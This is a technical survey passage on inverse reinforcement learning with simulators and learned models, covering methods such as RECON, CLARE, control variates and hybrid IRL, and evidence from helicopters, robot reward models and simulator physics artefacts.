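If some real interaction is possible, the learner can use it to fill the gaps. A cautious policy collects this data poorly because it avoids the places where the model is uncertain. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a second policy, the explorer, solely to gather transitions. Its method, RECON, is for imitation learning, but the problem of improving the model is the same in reward inference.

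Both policies earn a score from a discriminator that recognises expert-like behaviour. The main policy loses reward for uncertainty, while the explorer gains reward for uncertainty if the main policy could recover from the state the explorer reaches. To estimate whether it could recover, the method runs the main policy for five steps inside the model and checks whether its behaviour looks expert-like again in the last three. In a real episode of 500 steps, the explorer takes control for 15 bursts of ten steps each. Only the main policy is used after training.

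The closest comparison is CMIL, an earlier method with the same cautious main policy but no explorer. The table shows results from three random seeds with equal amounts of real interaction. The last column gives the change in the model's 15-step prediction error along expert trajectories.

| Task | Score with CMIL | Score with RECON | Change in model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 41% success | 100% success | −38% |
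| Walker | Return of 421 | Return of 594 | −17% |
| Closing a tap | 30% success | 70% success | −7% |
| Pressing a handle | 75% success | 70% success | −24% |
| Hammering | 0% success | 2.5% success | No real change |

The error fell on six of the eight tasks and barely changed on the other two. A more accurate model did not always improve the policy, as the handle task shows. An explorer that sought uncertainty without regard to recovery did worse later in training, most clearly on Walker and PointMaze. The policies also became more robust to some disturbances. When Chen and colleagues added a delay to Hopper's actions, the return was 596 with RECON and 409 with CMIL.

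They did not test an inferred reward, so the benefit for IRL is indirect. A smaller error in P̂ reduces the artefact, and the explorer concentrates on states close to the expert's, where the likelihood bound needs P̂ to be accurate. But an expert's preferences also show in the options they reject. If the model predicts that the forest track ends in a ditch from which no policy can recover, the explorer has little reason to try it. Avoiding the track is sensible for a real car, but the learner then can't tell whether the driver avoids it because of the ditch or the forest.

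## How much weight to give real and simulated data

A learner that can run a few rollouts in the real world and millions in a simulator has to decide how much to trust each. Teams that train reward models for robots on a mix of real and simulated recordings have to make the same decision. In IRL, the learner faces it at every reward update, because the gradient contains the current policy's average features, which the learner can estimate from either source.

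Suppose the feature is the number of interstate miles per trip. The learner runs n trips in the real world, and the mileage varies between trips with variance σ². The average of these trips has no systematic error, only a squared error from chance of about σ²/n. A simulator can produce so many trips that chance hardly matters, but its average is off by a fixed bias b. If the simulator gets weight w and the real trips get 1 − w, the expected squared error is

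w² b² + (1 − w)² σ²/n

which is smallest when

w = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + b²)

With σ = 2 and b = 0.5, the best weight on the simulator is 0.29 for 40 real trips and 0.04 for 400. The formula is easier to interpret as w = k / (n + k), where n is the number of real trips and k = σ²/b². Here k is 16, so the simulator is worth 16 real trips, however many the learner has. Halving the bias b would make it worth 64.

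An IRL algorithm repeats this estimate at every update, which is a reason to give the simulator even less weight. Chance errors partly cancel over successive small updates, while the simulator's bias shifts each update in the same direction. Ten updates near the end of training, each with 40 fresh trips, provide roughly as much real evidence as a single estimate from 400 trips, so a simulator weight near 0.04 is probably better than 0.29.

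### Measuring the simulator's bias

The formula requires b, which has to be estimated from real data. The obvious estimate is the simulator's average minus the real average. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* that this difference is at least as noisy as the real average when the two averages are independent. With 40 trips, the standard error of the difference is 0.32 miles. If the estimate of b is one standard error too low, the simulator gets a weight of 0.75, and if it is one standard error too high, the weight is 0.13.

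Oberst's team studied a simple rule that replaces b² in the formula with the squared difference between the two averages. The table applies this rule to the interstate example, assuming normally distributed errors, and shows the expected squared error as a multiple of the error from using the real trips alone.

| Real trips | Learner knows b | Learner estimates b from the same trips |
|---|---|---|
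| 40 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 400 | 0.96 | 1.12 |

A learner that has to estimate the bias would therefore do better to ignore this simulator. If the simulator had no bias, the rule would cut the error by about half, so whether to use it depends on what the team already believes about the bias b.

Oberst and colleagues explain that for a single average, no way of combining the two sources beats using the real data alone at every possible bias. In one of their simulations, with two equally noisy estimates, the simple rule helped until the bias reached about two standard errors of the real average. Most of the methods they compared did worst when the bias was three to five standard errors, which is large enough to do damage but still hard to detect.

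Having several features helps somewhat. Charles Stein showed that when a learner estimates three or more averages together, moving them all slightly towards another set of values can reduce their total squared error, whatever the true averages are. The Pittsburgh taxi model had 22 features, so moving its averages a little towards a simulator's might be safe overall. The error in any single feature can still increase, which matters when the goal is to learn how the driver feels about left turns.

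### How CLARE weights three kinds of data

CLARE, the offline method by Yue and colleagues, combines expert demonstrations, lower-quality recordings and model rollouts, and gives each recording its own weight. Each reward update reduces the loss

L(r) = Z E_model(r) − E_expert(r) − E_data(β r) + Z ψ(r)

where E_model averages over the rollouts, E_expert over the demonstrations and E_data over all the recordings together. The weight β(s, a) can differ for every recorded state and action, Z = 1 + E_data(β) keeps the two sides in balance, and ψ discourages large rewards. Reducing the loss raises the reward on demonstrations and on recordings with a positive β, and lowers it on model rollouts. If β is zero everywhere, this is ordinary maximum-entropy IRL in a learned simulator.

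Yue and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's visits in the model stay close to a blend of the recordings, (ρ_expert + β ρ_data) / Z. Choosing β therefore means choosing which behaviour to imitate. They base the choice on a bound. For true rewards between −1 and 1, the policy's average reward per step in the real world falls short of the expert's by at most

2γ/(1 − γ) × E_model(m) + 2 D(model visits, demonstrations) + 2 D(demonstrations, expert)

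Here m(s, a) is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, and D is the total variation distance, the share of visits that two distributions place differently. The first term grows when the learner goes where the model is wrong, and the second grows when it departs from the demonstrations. The last term reflects how well the limited demonstrations represent the expert, which the learner cannot change.

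Moving a visit away from the demonstrated behaviour adds 2 to the second term, so it lowers the total only if it reduces the first term by more than 2. The best target therefore copies the demonstrations except where the model is sufficiently less accurate than at its best point, and moves those visits to the places the model predicts best. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier on m is 198, so the target drops expert behaviour wherever the model misplaces about one percentage point more probability than at its best point. The target may also be unreachable, since a driver may have to cross a poorly modelled bridge to get to a well-modelled road. The algorithm then finds the closest visits that the model allows.

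In practice m is unknown, so Yue's team substitutes the largest spread that any network in an ensemble predicts. The user sets a threshold u for this spread. Expert recordings above u get a negative β that cancels their contribution to the loss, and the weight they lose is divided equally among all recordings below u, expert or not.

Suppose there are 5,000 expert and 5,000 lower-quality recordings, and 1,000 of each exceed the threshold. The rule removes 20% of the expert set's weight and divides it equally among the remaining 8,000 recordings. Each remaining expert recording then counts nine times as much as each remaining lower-quality one, and the lower-quality set makes up a tenth of the target. If no expert recording exceeded the threshold, the lower-quality set would get no weight in the loss, although it would still help to fit the model.

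The next table shows average returns on four simulated robots, with 10,000 recorded steps in total. The alternatives were four existing offline methods and a simple combination of maximum-entropy IRL with offline reinforcement learning.

| Recordings and method | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half expert, half random: CLARE | 2,874 | 1,892 | 1,960 | 1,114 |
| Half expert, half random: best alternative | 257 | 524 | 1,000 | 124 |
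| Half expert, half medium: CLARE | 3,613 | 2,135 | 3,879 | 4,889 |
| Half expert, half medium: best alternative | 1,677 | 2,050 | 2,146 | 2,958 |
| All expert: CLARE | 4,991 | 2,605 | 3,940 | 4,975 |
| All expert: best alternative | 2,445 | 2,854 | 1,798 | 3,751 |
| The expert itself | 5,010 | 3,603 | 5,173 | 10,749 |

CLARE came first in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Yue and colleagues chose u separately for each case by looking at the scores, which a learner without the true reward could not do. This probably did not decide the outcome, because in their tuning results CLARE won the same 11 comparisons with u fixed at 0.6. Zeng and colleagues and Ahn and colleagues later reported comparisons less favourable to CLARE.

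The value of the lower-quality recordings depended on what they contained. With 5,000 expert steps alone, CLARE scored 1,714 on HalfCheetah. Adding 5,000 medium steps raised this to 4,889, almost as much as adding 5,000 more expert steps did. Adding 5,000 random steps lowered it to 1,114. On the other three robots, random steps made little difference.

### The expert's taste or the modeller's caution

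Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL also lowers the reward on rollouts, so lowering it is not by itself evidence that a method is cautious. But CLARE changes the visits that the policy has to match based on how uncertain the model is.

Suppose a driver takes the main road on 60% of trips and a bridge on the other 40%, with the same consequences either way. If the driver is soft-optimal, they value the bridge 0.41 less than the main road. Now suppose ice makes speeds on the bridge vary, so the ensemble predicts a wide spread there and every bridge trip exceeds the threshold. CLARE removes these trips from the target. The updates then lower the bridge's reward until the policy nearly abandons the bridge or ψ stops the decrease. Someone reading the reward would conclude that the driver strongly dislikes the bridge, even though they take it on 40% of trips.

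The offline maximum-likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues errs in the opposite direction, because its penalty for uncertainty leads to a bonus in the inferred reward. Given the same driver and model, one cautious method would infer a strong dislike of the bridge and the other an unusual fondness for it. The driver's preferences are the same in each case, so both distortions come from the modeller's caution.

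The evidence from CLARE's learned reward fits this reading. Yue and colleagues used that reward to train a new policy in the true environment, and the policy learned well and more stably than one trained on the true reward. They attribute the stability to the learned reward's conservatism, which penalises risk. This is useful for training a robot, but it also means that the learned reward includes a penalty that the true reward does not.

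Caution can be built into the Q function instead of the reward's loss. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) argues for this on grounds of efficiency. Even if the reward is low everywhere off the expert's path, an ordinary algorithm may have to try every branch of a large tree to discover this, whereas a pessimistic Q function assigns low values to unfamiliar actions from the start. The Q function is also a better place for caution if someone intends to interpret the learned reward, though the bonus in Zeng's method shows that caution in the policy search can still affect the reward indirectly.

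### Control variates

The methods above accept some bias in exchange for less noise. A control variate uses a simulator to reduce noise without adding bias. Suppose the learner repeats each real trip in the simulator, with the same start, destination and traffic. Let X be the real mileage and Y the simulated mileage. The learner then averages

X − λ (Y − E Y)

over the real trips, where E Y is the average of a very large number of simulated trips. If the 40 real trips happened to be unusually long, their simulated copies probably were too, and the term in brackets subtracts the excess. A simulator that adds half a mile to every trip adds it to both Y and E Y, so the bias cancels.

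*Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2022) gives the best coefficient, which in this notation is λ = ρ σ_X / σ_Y, where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. This coefficient multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.8, 40 real trips are as informative as 111, and 400 are as informative as 1,111. Ideal mixing added the equivalent of only 16 trips in both cases. Matching that takes a correlation of 0.53 with 40 trips and 0.2 with 400.

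Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, applied the idea to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known. Their task was to estimate the Q function of a policy. The usual approach minimises the square of the temporal-difference error δ, which is the gap between the current estimate Q(s, a) and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Adding simulated transitions to the training data gives Q the wrong targets whenever the simulator's dynamics are wrong. Hemo's team instead minimises

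E_real(δ_real² − λ δ_sim²) + λ E_sim(w δ_sim²)

To calculate δ_sim for a real recording, the method resets the simulator to the recorded state and repeats the recorded action. The weight w is how often that state-action pair occurs in the real data divided by how often it occurs in the simulated data. With the correct w, the two simulated terms cancel on average.

The gradient of this loss has the same expected value as the gradient from real data alone and, with the best λ, its variance is never larger. The proof also shows that the simulator can reduce the noise from which states and actions the recordings happen to include, but not the randomness of the real next states, because it draws its own independently. At the fork, if too many real trips happened to end in the ditch, the simulator could not correct for it.

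The guarantee assumes that w is known. In the experiments, Hemo and colleagues estimated w with a classifier and prevented the loss from going below zero to keep training stable. Both steps can reintroduce some bias.

In a test on a simulated humanoid, the "real" gravity was weaker than the simulator's and tilted. Ordinary mixing had the lowest error when real data were scarcest, but control variates did better from about 2,000 real samples and had lower error than real data alone at every sample size. Mixing with 80% simulated data eventually did worse than using no simulator, which is consistent with the calculation with 40 and 400 trips.

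Hemo and colleagues also trained policies for two robots at three levels of mismatch. The method adjusts λ during training, and the table shows the average λ.

| Mismatch | Ant | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Medium | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Large | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The method relied less on the simulator as the simulator got worse, without anyone having to measure the bias. With small and medium mismatches, it performed about as well as the alternatives. With a large mismatch, it was clearly best on Ant and tied for best on Walker2d, where ordinary mixing deteriorated.

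No one seems to have published an application of control variates to IRL. Hemo's team lists earlier uses only in policy gradients and in evaluating policies from recorded data. One likely obstacle is that the method needs some real data for each policy it evaluates, while IRL researchers often use simulators to avoid running unfinished policies in the real world. The simulator must also be able to start from any recorded state, which is difficult if the recordings leave out part of the state.

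Correcting the policy's average features would not remove the artefact. Suppose the learner at the fork could measure perfectly how often its policy takes each real road, but still planned in the simulator that gives the short road a success rate of 0.95. Its policy would match the driver's 31% only if the reward included the same penalty of 1.35. The learner would have to correct the values it plans with, which is closer to what Hemo and colleagues do.

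The closest work within IRL is by van der Laan and colleagues, on debiased estimation. They estimate quantities that depend on the hidden reward, such as the reward a driver would get if a road closed and the driver chose again among the remaining roads. The estimator starts from a fitted policy and fitted transition probabilities, then uses the real trajectories to correct for the main effect of errors in both. It also provides confidence intervals, which flexible IRL methods usually lack. A simulator with a fixed bias could not simply replace the fitted transition probabilities, because the theory holds only if their errors shrink as the data accumulate.

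### Mixing expert and learner data to save interaction

Ren and colleagues mix data for a different purpose in their method, hybrid IRL: to avoid a full search for the best policy under every candidate reward. They train the policy on the expert's transitions as well as its own. The expert's transitions show where the high rewards are, so the policy doesn't have to find them by exploring.

One version, HyPE, fits a Q function to both kinds of data. The other, HyPER, fits a dynamics model to equal numbers of expert and learner trajectories and trains the policy inside that model, starting from states in the demonstrations. With the equal split, the model learns from the states the expert visits and those the learner currently visits.

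The guarantee rests on the observation that the learner does not need the best policy for every candidate reward. It only has to do about as well as the expert, on average, over the whole sequence of candidates. After T rounds with H steps per episode,

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ A_T + H B_T

where J is the return under the true reward. A_T is the learner's average shortfall against the expert under the candidate rewards, and B_T is the average regret of the reward updates, meaning how much worse they did at separating expert from learner than the best fixed reward would have done. B_T vanishes as the rounds accumulate.

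For HyPER, A_T is at most (ε_π + 2√ε_M) H², where ε_π and ε_M are the average regrets in choosing the policy and the model. With H = 100 steps and rewards between −1 and 1, two returns can differ by at most 200, so the bound is uninformative unless ε_M is below 0.0001.

This result concerns the policy's performance and does not guarantee that any candidate reward resembles the true one. Each candidate only has to score the expert above the learner's earlier policies. Ren and colleagues stress that the expert need not be optimal under it. The proof also doesn't require the candidates to converge, so even the last one isn't guaranteed to describe the expert.

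The method works well for imitating experts. On simulated walking robots, both versions approached expert performance with less interaction than earlier methods, and HyPER ran for only 150,000 real steps, compared with a million for the model-free methods. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, all the earlier interactive methods earned no reward. HyPE did worse there than copying the expert's actions, but HyPER did better. HyPER also matched the performance of copying with about a tenth of the interaction HyPE needed, even when HyPE could restart from the expert's states.

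### When a mixture does worse than one source

Adding a second source of data can also make the result worse than using either source alone. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) tested this in ordinary reinforcement learning on HalfCheetah. Gravity in the simulator was twice as strong as in reality. The recordings left out a variable that the recorded agent had used to choose its actions, a problem known as hidden confounding.

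Two of the tested methods combine real and simulated data. H2O adjusts the values of simulated transitions according to how far the simulator seems to depart from the recordings. HyMOPO trains a network to predict the error in the simulator's next state and adds the correction. The table shows scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. For real data alone and simulated data alone, it shows the score of the best method tested.

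| Recordings | Missing variable | Simulator alone | Recordings alone | H2O | HyMOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Minor | 35.3 | 60.6 | 54.3 | 75.2 |
| Medium | Important | 35.3 | 46.5 | 34.5 | 35.2 |
| Medium-replay | Minor | 35.3 | 58.7 | 49.9 | 66.5 |
| Medium-replay | Important | 35.3 | 42.5 | 22.7 | 37.1 |
| Medium-expert | Minor | 35.3 | 91.4 | 34.3 | 99.3 |
| Medium-expert | Important | 35.3 | 74.3 | 18.7 | 27.0 |

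HyMOPO beat either source alone whenever the missing variable was minor, but never when it was important. H2O did not beat the better source in any row. In the last row, both methods did worse than the simulator alone, even though they also had recordings from which another method scored 74. Each score is an average over only three random seeds, but the largest gaps are far bigger than the variation between seeds.

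These results also cast doubt on the assumption, made in the calculation for interstate miles, that the real data are free of bias. A numerical example from Linial and colleagues, adapted here to roads, shows how recordings can mislead. In light traffic, road A gets the driver to work on time 50% of the time and road B 33%. In heavy traffic, the figures are 25% and 17%. A is always the better road, but this driver takes A only in heavy traffic and B only in light traffic. If the recordings leave out the traffic, they show A succeeding 25% of the time and B 33%, however many trips they contain.

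The driver gives up punctuality to take B on most days, perhaps because they like the view. A learner that took its dynamics from these recordings would miss this preference, because B would appear to be the more reliable road and that would explain most of the driver's choices. More recordings would not correct the error, but the formula for w would give them ever more weight. A rough simulator that includes traffic could predict the results of taking each road better than thousands of real trips.

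## Evidence from physical robots and vehicles

In experiments on physical machines, researchers usually have no true reward to compare with the one they inferred. Instead, they train a policy on the inferred reward, run it and report whether it completes the task. This test suits someone who needs a working robot, but it is a poor way to check whether the inferred reward matches the expert's.

At the fork, an engineer who tested both rewards' policies on the real road would even keep the inferred reward and discard the true one. A planner that uses the driver's true reward in the optimistic simulator chooses the short road, so it ends up in the real ditch one time in five. With the inferred reward, the spurious penalty of 1.35 makes the planner choose the long road, and it always arrives.

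Most cases are less perverse, but a single result is still weak evidence about the reward. Suppose an engineer expects a policy to work 80% of the time if its reward is right, and 60% of the time if the reward contains simulator artefacts. If the engineer starts at even odds, a success raises the probability that the reward is right to only 57%. A failure is somewhat more informative, lowering it to 33%, but a robot with the right reward can also fail because of a bad simulator, a noisy sensor or a poorly trained policy.

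### The Stanford helicopter

Between 2006 and 2010, a group at Stanford taught a model helicopter to fly aerobatics by learning from a human pilot. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues report the first autonomous flips and rolls at low speed. The helicopter also flew "funnels", which are steep sideways circles with the tail or nose pointing at the centre.

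The pilot's flights supplied both the data for a simulator and the behaviour to match. For the flips and rolls, the simulator came from five minutes of flight in which the pilot moved each of the four controls back and forth at varying speeds. Regression on these recordings gave equations that predict the helicopter's accelerations from its motion and the controls. All the data came from upright flight because the sensors worked poorly upside down, although a flip takes the helicopter through inverted flight. The equations still worked in inverted flight because they treat gravity separately and assume that the other forces, measured relative to the helicopter's body, don't depend on which way up it is.

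The team improved the simulator without deliberate exploration, because an algorithm that sought out poorly modelled states would have crashed the helicopter. They flew only controllers that already worked in simulation. If a controller flew badly, they used the recording of that flight in the next version of the simulator. The first version was good enough for flips and rolls, but the funnels took two rounds of this procedure.

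The reward had 24 features, including squared errors in position, speed and orientation, the size of the control inputs, and how much those inputs changed from one moment to the next. To weight them, Abbeel and colleagues recorded a pilot's flight and ran Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning algorithm. Its intermediate weights often produced controllers that were unsafe to fly. The team therefore set the weights by hand, finding the features on which the controller differed most from the pilot and raising or lowering their weights. This follows the logic of the IRL gradient, with a person choosing the size and direction of each step.

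For the flip, about an hour of such tuning produced a controller that could flip indefinitely in the simulator but oscillated on the real helicopter. The pilot's flips showed no such oscillation, so the team increased the penalty on changes in the controls, which produced the final controller.

That penalty looks very much like a simulator artefact. Rapid switching of the controls apparently did little harm in the simulator, but it made the real helicopter unstable. The artefact formula predicts such a penalty, and the engineers added it by hand. The pilot may also have preferred smooth control, but a pilot who just disliked moving the sticks quickly would not fly flips, which require fast changes. The controller had to make an exception for flips, so it first planned a sequence of inputs for the manoeuvre and then penalised only departures from that plan.

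The helicopter flew very well. In one test it flew 12 circuits of a funnel with a typical position error of 1.5 metres, an accuracy that expert pilots can maintain for one or two circuits at most. This is strong evidence that the controller, simulator and reward worked together. We can infer little from it about the pilot's own trade-offs, because the engineers chose the final weights, which partly compensated for the simulator's faults.

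*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) described a method that relied less on the reward's details. The pilot demonstrated each manoeuvre about ten times, and the team kept roughly the five best attempts. These differed in their flaws and timing, so an algorithm aligned them in time and estimated the path the pilot had intended to fly. The reward then penalised departures from this path.

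The simulator's baseline model, built from twenty minutes of general flight data, was good near level flight but sometimes wrong by up to 3g of vertical acceleration in aggressive manoeuvres. The team attributed most of this error to what the model's state left out. A helicopter stirs up the air around it, and the motion of that air affects how the helicopter responds next. The aligned demonstrations supplied local corrections, because the same disturbances recurred at about the same point in each attempt. These corrections work for a manoeuvre that the pilot has flown many times, but they don't make the simulator accurate elsewhere.

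If the helicopter still flew poorly, the procedure used the new flight to improve the simulator and left the reward unchanged. In 2006, the team had instead responded to the oscillating flip by changing the reward. Either change can produce a good flight, but changing the reward adds the simulator's faults to the description of what the pilot wants.

Abbeel and colleagues also found that a fairly wide range of rewards worked well, probably because the target path was already close to one the helicopter could fly. They could therefore teach it new manoeuvres in less than an hour, but a successful flight was weak evidence for one set of reward weights over another.

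### Rollouts on the robot itself

Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced guided cost learning in 2016. The algorithm updates the reward by comparing demonstrations with recordings of the real robot running its current policy, rather than with simulated rollouts.

The current policy is not yet soft-optimal for the current reward, so the recordings need weights. Under the 2008 maximum-entropy model, the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to exp r(τ), where r(τ) is its total reward, times the probability that the world produces those transitions. The robot generated the trajectory with probability π(τ), the product of its action probabilities, times the same transition probabilities. The weight is the ratio of the two:

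w(τ) ∝ exp r(τ) / π(τ)

The transition probabilities cancel, so this step needs no simulator. If the policy was equally likely to produce two trajectories with total rewards of 3 and 1, the first counts about 7.4 times as much as the second. The method fits simple local models of the dynamics to help improve the policy, but the rollouts in the comparison are still real.

This removes the simulator from the comparison but brings back the cost and danger of running unfinished policies on a real machine. Also, if the policy is far from soft-optimal, a few recordings can receive nearly all the weight, which makes the average noisy.

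Real rollouts also don't correct errors in the model of the expert. For example, the 2008 model treats lucky outcomes as choices. At the fork, even with the true reward and perfect knowledge of the road, it predicts the driver takes the short road on 68% of trips. The real share is 31%, so the learner would infer a penalty of about 1.58 for the short road, which is slightly worse than the penalty caused by the faulty simulator. The problem is much smaller for a robot arm whose movements are nearly deterministic.

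### Reward models trained on video

Several groups now train general reward models that each work across many robots and tasks. Such a model takes a video and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table", and scores the robot's progress. It usually starts from a vision-language model, a neural network trained on large collections of images and text.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to score episodes from 1 to 5, using about 45,000 scored episodes from real robots. The public collections they used consist mostly of successes, so they created failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction the robot had not followed, or by ending the video before the robot had finished.

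Lee's team used simulation to choose the kind of reward and to check whether accurate rewards lead to good policies. In three simulated manipulation tasks with known rewards, policies learned faster from a model that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success or failure. Across several versions of the progress model, accuracy on unseen episodes correlated with the trained policy's performance (r = 0.83). On a real robot, policies trained with the team's larger model did better than those trained with the commercial model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as those trained on scores from people.

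In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained on a much larger data mixture that includes simulation. The next table groups the recordings by type and counts camera views and subtasks separately where the data provide them.

| Recordings | Total | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Expert robot demonstrations | 846,139 | 1,809 |
| Paired human and robot recordings | 35,902 | Part of one set of 3,596 |
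| Mixed successes and failures | 140,299 | 102,202 |
| Human videos only | 37,030 | 0 |

Simulation supplies about a tenth of all the recordings but about 73% of the sets that contain both successes and failures. These sets matter more than their size suggests because they give the model examples of failure.

Robometer learns from successful demonstrations by predicting the fraction of the task completed at each frame. Failed attempts have no obvious completion fraction, so the model also learns to predict which of two videos better follows an instruction. The pairs include a success and a failure at the same task, videos of two different tasks, and a video and a partly reversed copy in which the robot seems to undo its work.

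### What the simulated recordings contributed

Robometer's ablations, which removed parts of the training, do not measure the effect of the simulated data alone. The closest experiment removed the recordings of failed attempts, both simulated and real. The researchers tested each version on robots and scenes outside the training data. In the table, the ranking score is 1 if the model orders every pair of attempts correctly and −1 if it reverses every pair.

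| Training | Ranking score | Average gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, without failed recordings | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed recordings | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons helped even without recorded failures, and adding the failures improved the results further. Simulation probably contributed to that further improvement, since most of the mixed recordings are simulated, but a smaller set of real failures might have worked as well or better.

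A second comparison gives a similar result and has the same weakness. When Liang and colleagues trained their model only on RoboReward's real-robot data, it scored 0.55 on the ranking test, compared with 0.64 when trained on the full mixture. The full mixture did better on four of the six groups of test recordings and worse on the other two. But the full mixture was more than twenty times larger than the real-robot data and included many more kinds of robot, so the difference cannot be attributed to simulation.

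The model trained on real robots also transferred well to simulation. On successful recordings from one simulated benchmark, its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with elapsed time, compared with 0.95 for the model trained on the full mixture. On another simulated benchmark the gap was larger, at 0.74 against 0.93. Simulated images are therefore not always a serious obstacle. But the measure is lenient, since a model could score perfectly by counting frames.

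Liang's team then used the scores to train a real robot arm to lift a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The arm started with a pretrained policy that succeeded 20% of the time. After about 40 minutes of practice, it succeeded in 85% of trials with Robometer's rewards and 55% with rewards from the smaller RoboReward model. Each figure comes from 20 trials (17 successes against 11), so chance could account for part of the gap.

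The errors in the scores are better evidence about the rewards than the final success rates. During practice, RoboReward declared success 51 times, and 45 of those declarations were wrong, often because the arm had handled the wrong object. Robometer declared success 18 times and was always correct. The final success rates show that Robometer worked better, but not that RoboReward rewarded moving objects other than the bowl.

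### How progress scores differ from classical IRL

These models infer a reward from behaviour by ordinary supervised learning, using labels based on the assumption that a successful video shows steady progress. They omit most of what defines IRL. Training does not require transition dynamics or compare a policy's rollouts with the expert's, and it does not assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal.

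A progress model also scores only whether a robot is completing the task in the instruction, whereas classical IRL is used to infer preferences, such as how a particular driver trades time against safety. Two people who load a dishwasher with very different degrees of care would both receive a full score if they finish. The instruction removes much of the ambiguity about the goal, but the score leaves out most of the preferences that classical IRL is meant to recover.

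When the reward update doesn't use a simulator, the artefact from wrong transition probabilities cannot arise in its usual form, but dynamics can still affect the labels. Suppose a person guiding a real arm takes eight seconds to reach a cup and two to lift it. The frame in which the gripper reaches the cup is then scored 0.8. If a simulated arm reaches the cup in three seconds and also takes two to lift it, the same situation is scored 0.6. The scores differ because the label depends on how quickly the arm can move, even though the cup is equally important in both cases.

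A progress score also resembles the value V(s) more than the reward r(s, a), because it measures how close the robot is to finishing. Using it as the reward at every step could encourage a robot to stop just short of finishing, since an arm that stays at 0.9 receives 0.9 per step, whereas finishing ends the episode. In the bowl task, Liang and colleagues subtracted 1 from every step's score until the robot succeeded, so staying at 0.9 gave a reward of −0.1 per step. The robot's success therefore depended on both the learned score and a penalty that the researchers chose.

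### Policies that exploit bad physics

Simulated training is riskier when the policy learns inside the simulator, because the policy can adapt to the simulator's mistakes. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (Pham, 2026) compared four versions of objects such as laptops, staplers and cabinets. People made one version by hand. Two others used a vision-language model's estimates of mass, joint stiffness and other physical properties, and the last refined such estimates using feedback from a simulator. A simulated arm then practised nine tasks with each version.

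On average, the arm succeeded 98% of the time with the refined objects and 11–46% with the others. The exception was closing the cabinet, where it succeeded every time with all four versions. Yet several of the cabinet drawers rebounded or oscillated after contact, unlike ordinary drawers. The policies succeeded anyway by pushing repeatedly. Pham concludes that task success is not enough to judge whether a simulated object is realistic.

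When a person closes a real drawer and lets go, it stays shut, but this simulated drawer springs open. An IRL learner using the simulator would need to explain why the person lets go anyway. According to the artefact formula, it would add a reward for letting go, as if the person valued that in itself. This is one task out of nine, and Pham identified the behaviour by watching it, so the result shows that policies can exploit bad physics but not how often they do.

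In an October 2026 audit, *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues found that a different fault mostly hurts policies. They recorded every physics step in several robot benchmarks and looked for objects that began moving faster than gravity or the robot could explain. In one episode, a robot put a can in a basket and released it. The can shot out at 22 metres per second, and the benchmark recorded the episode as a failure.

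The cause was a fixed threshold in PhysX, the physics engine. Small pieces of a thin wall were below this threshold, so PhysX detected an overlap between the can and basket when there was none. The typical false overlap was 21.5 millimetres. PhysX removed it in a single 4-millisecond step, which corresponds to a speed of about 5.4 metres per second.

A robot policy called LingBot-VA succeeded in 1,870 of 2,060 episodes on the RoboTwin benchmark. Only 28 of the successes contained an artefact of this kind, compared with 52 of the 190 failures. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of 44 failures contained one. When Zhou and colleagues replayed those 40 with the same actions but made the objects separate more slowly, 21 became successes. The faulty physics also sometimes helped the policy, as 10 of the 19 successes with an artefact on these tasks failed on replay.

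Repairing the threshold raised LingBot-VA's success on the five tasks from 89 to 98 out of 100 new episodes, and barely changed its results on 39 other tasks. The repair also made the simulator's ranking of five models match their ranking on a real robot. On another benchmark, RoboDojo, correcting for artefacts changed no rankings among eight models, and the correlation with real success rates stayed at 0.81. These ejections therefore do not seem to explain why RoboDojo's results differ from those on real robots.

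The two studies are compatible. Zhou's team tested finished policies, while Pham's policies learned by trial and error in the faulty simulator, with millions of chances to find behaviour that worked there. Zhou's audit also looked for objects thrown by a contact, so it might miss a drawer with a badly tuned spring. IRL is closer to Pham's case when it trains a policy in the simulator after each reward update, so the audit's low rate of artefacts among successes is only modest reassurance for IRL.

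Ejections could still distort an inferred reward by affecting which demonstrations are kept. RoboTwin uses only starting positions from which its own scripted demonstration succeeds. On the can task it skipped 22 positions, and 16 of the failed demonstrations there contained an artefact. The demonstrations given to a learner would therefore all end with the can in the basket, while the learner's own rollouts would sometimes end with the can on the floor, however carefully it placed the can. An algorithm that matches outcomes would keep lowering the reward for a can on the floor, although no policy could prevent every ejection.

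### Driving in a simulator and on the road

A reward fitted to people's behaviour in a driving simulator may differ from one fitted to their behaviour on the road. To test this, researchers can have the same people drive the same route in both, infer a reward from each set of recordings and compare the two, although the comparison is harder to interpret than it seems.

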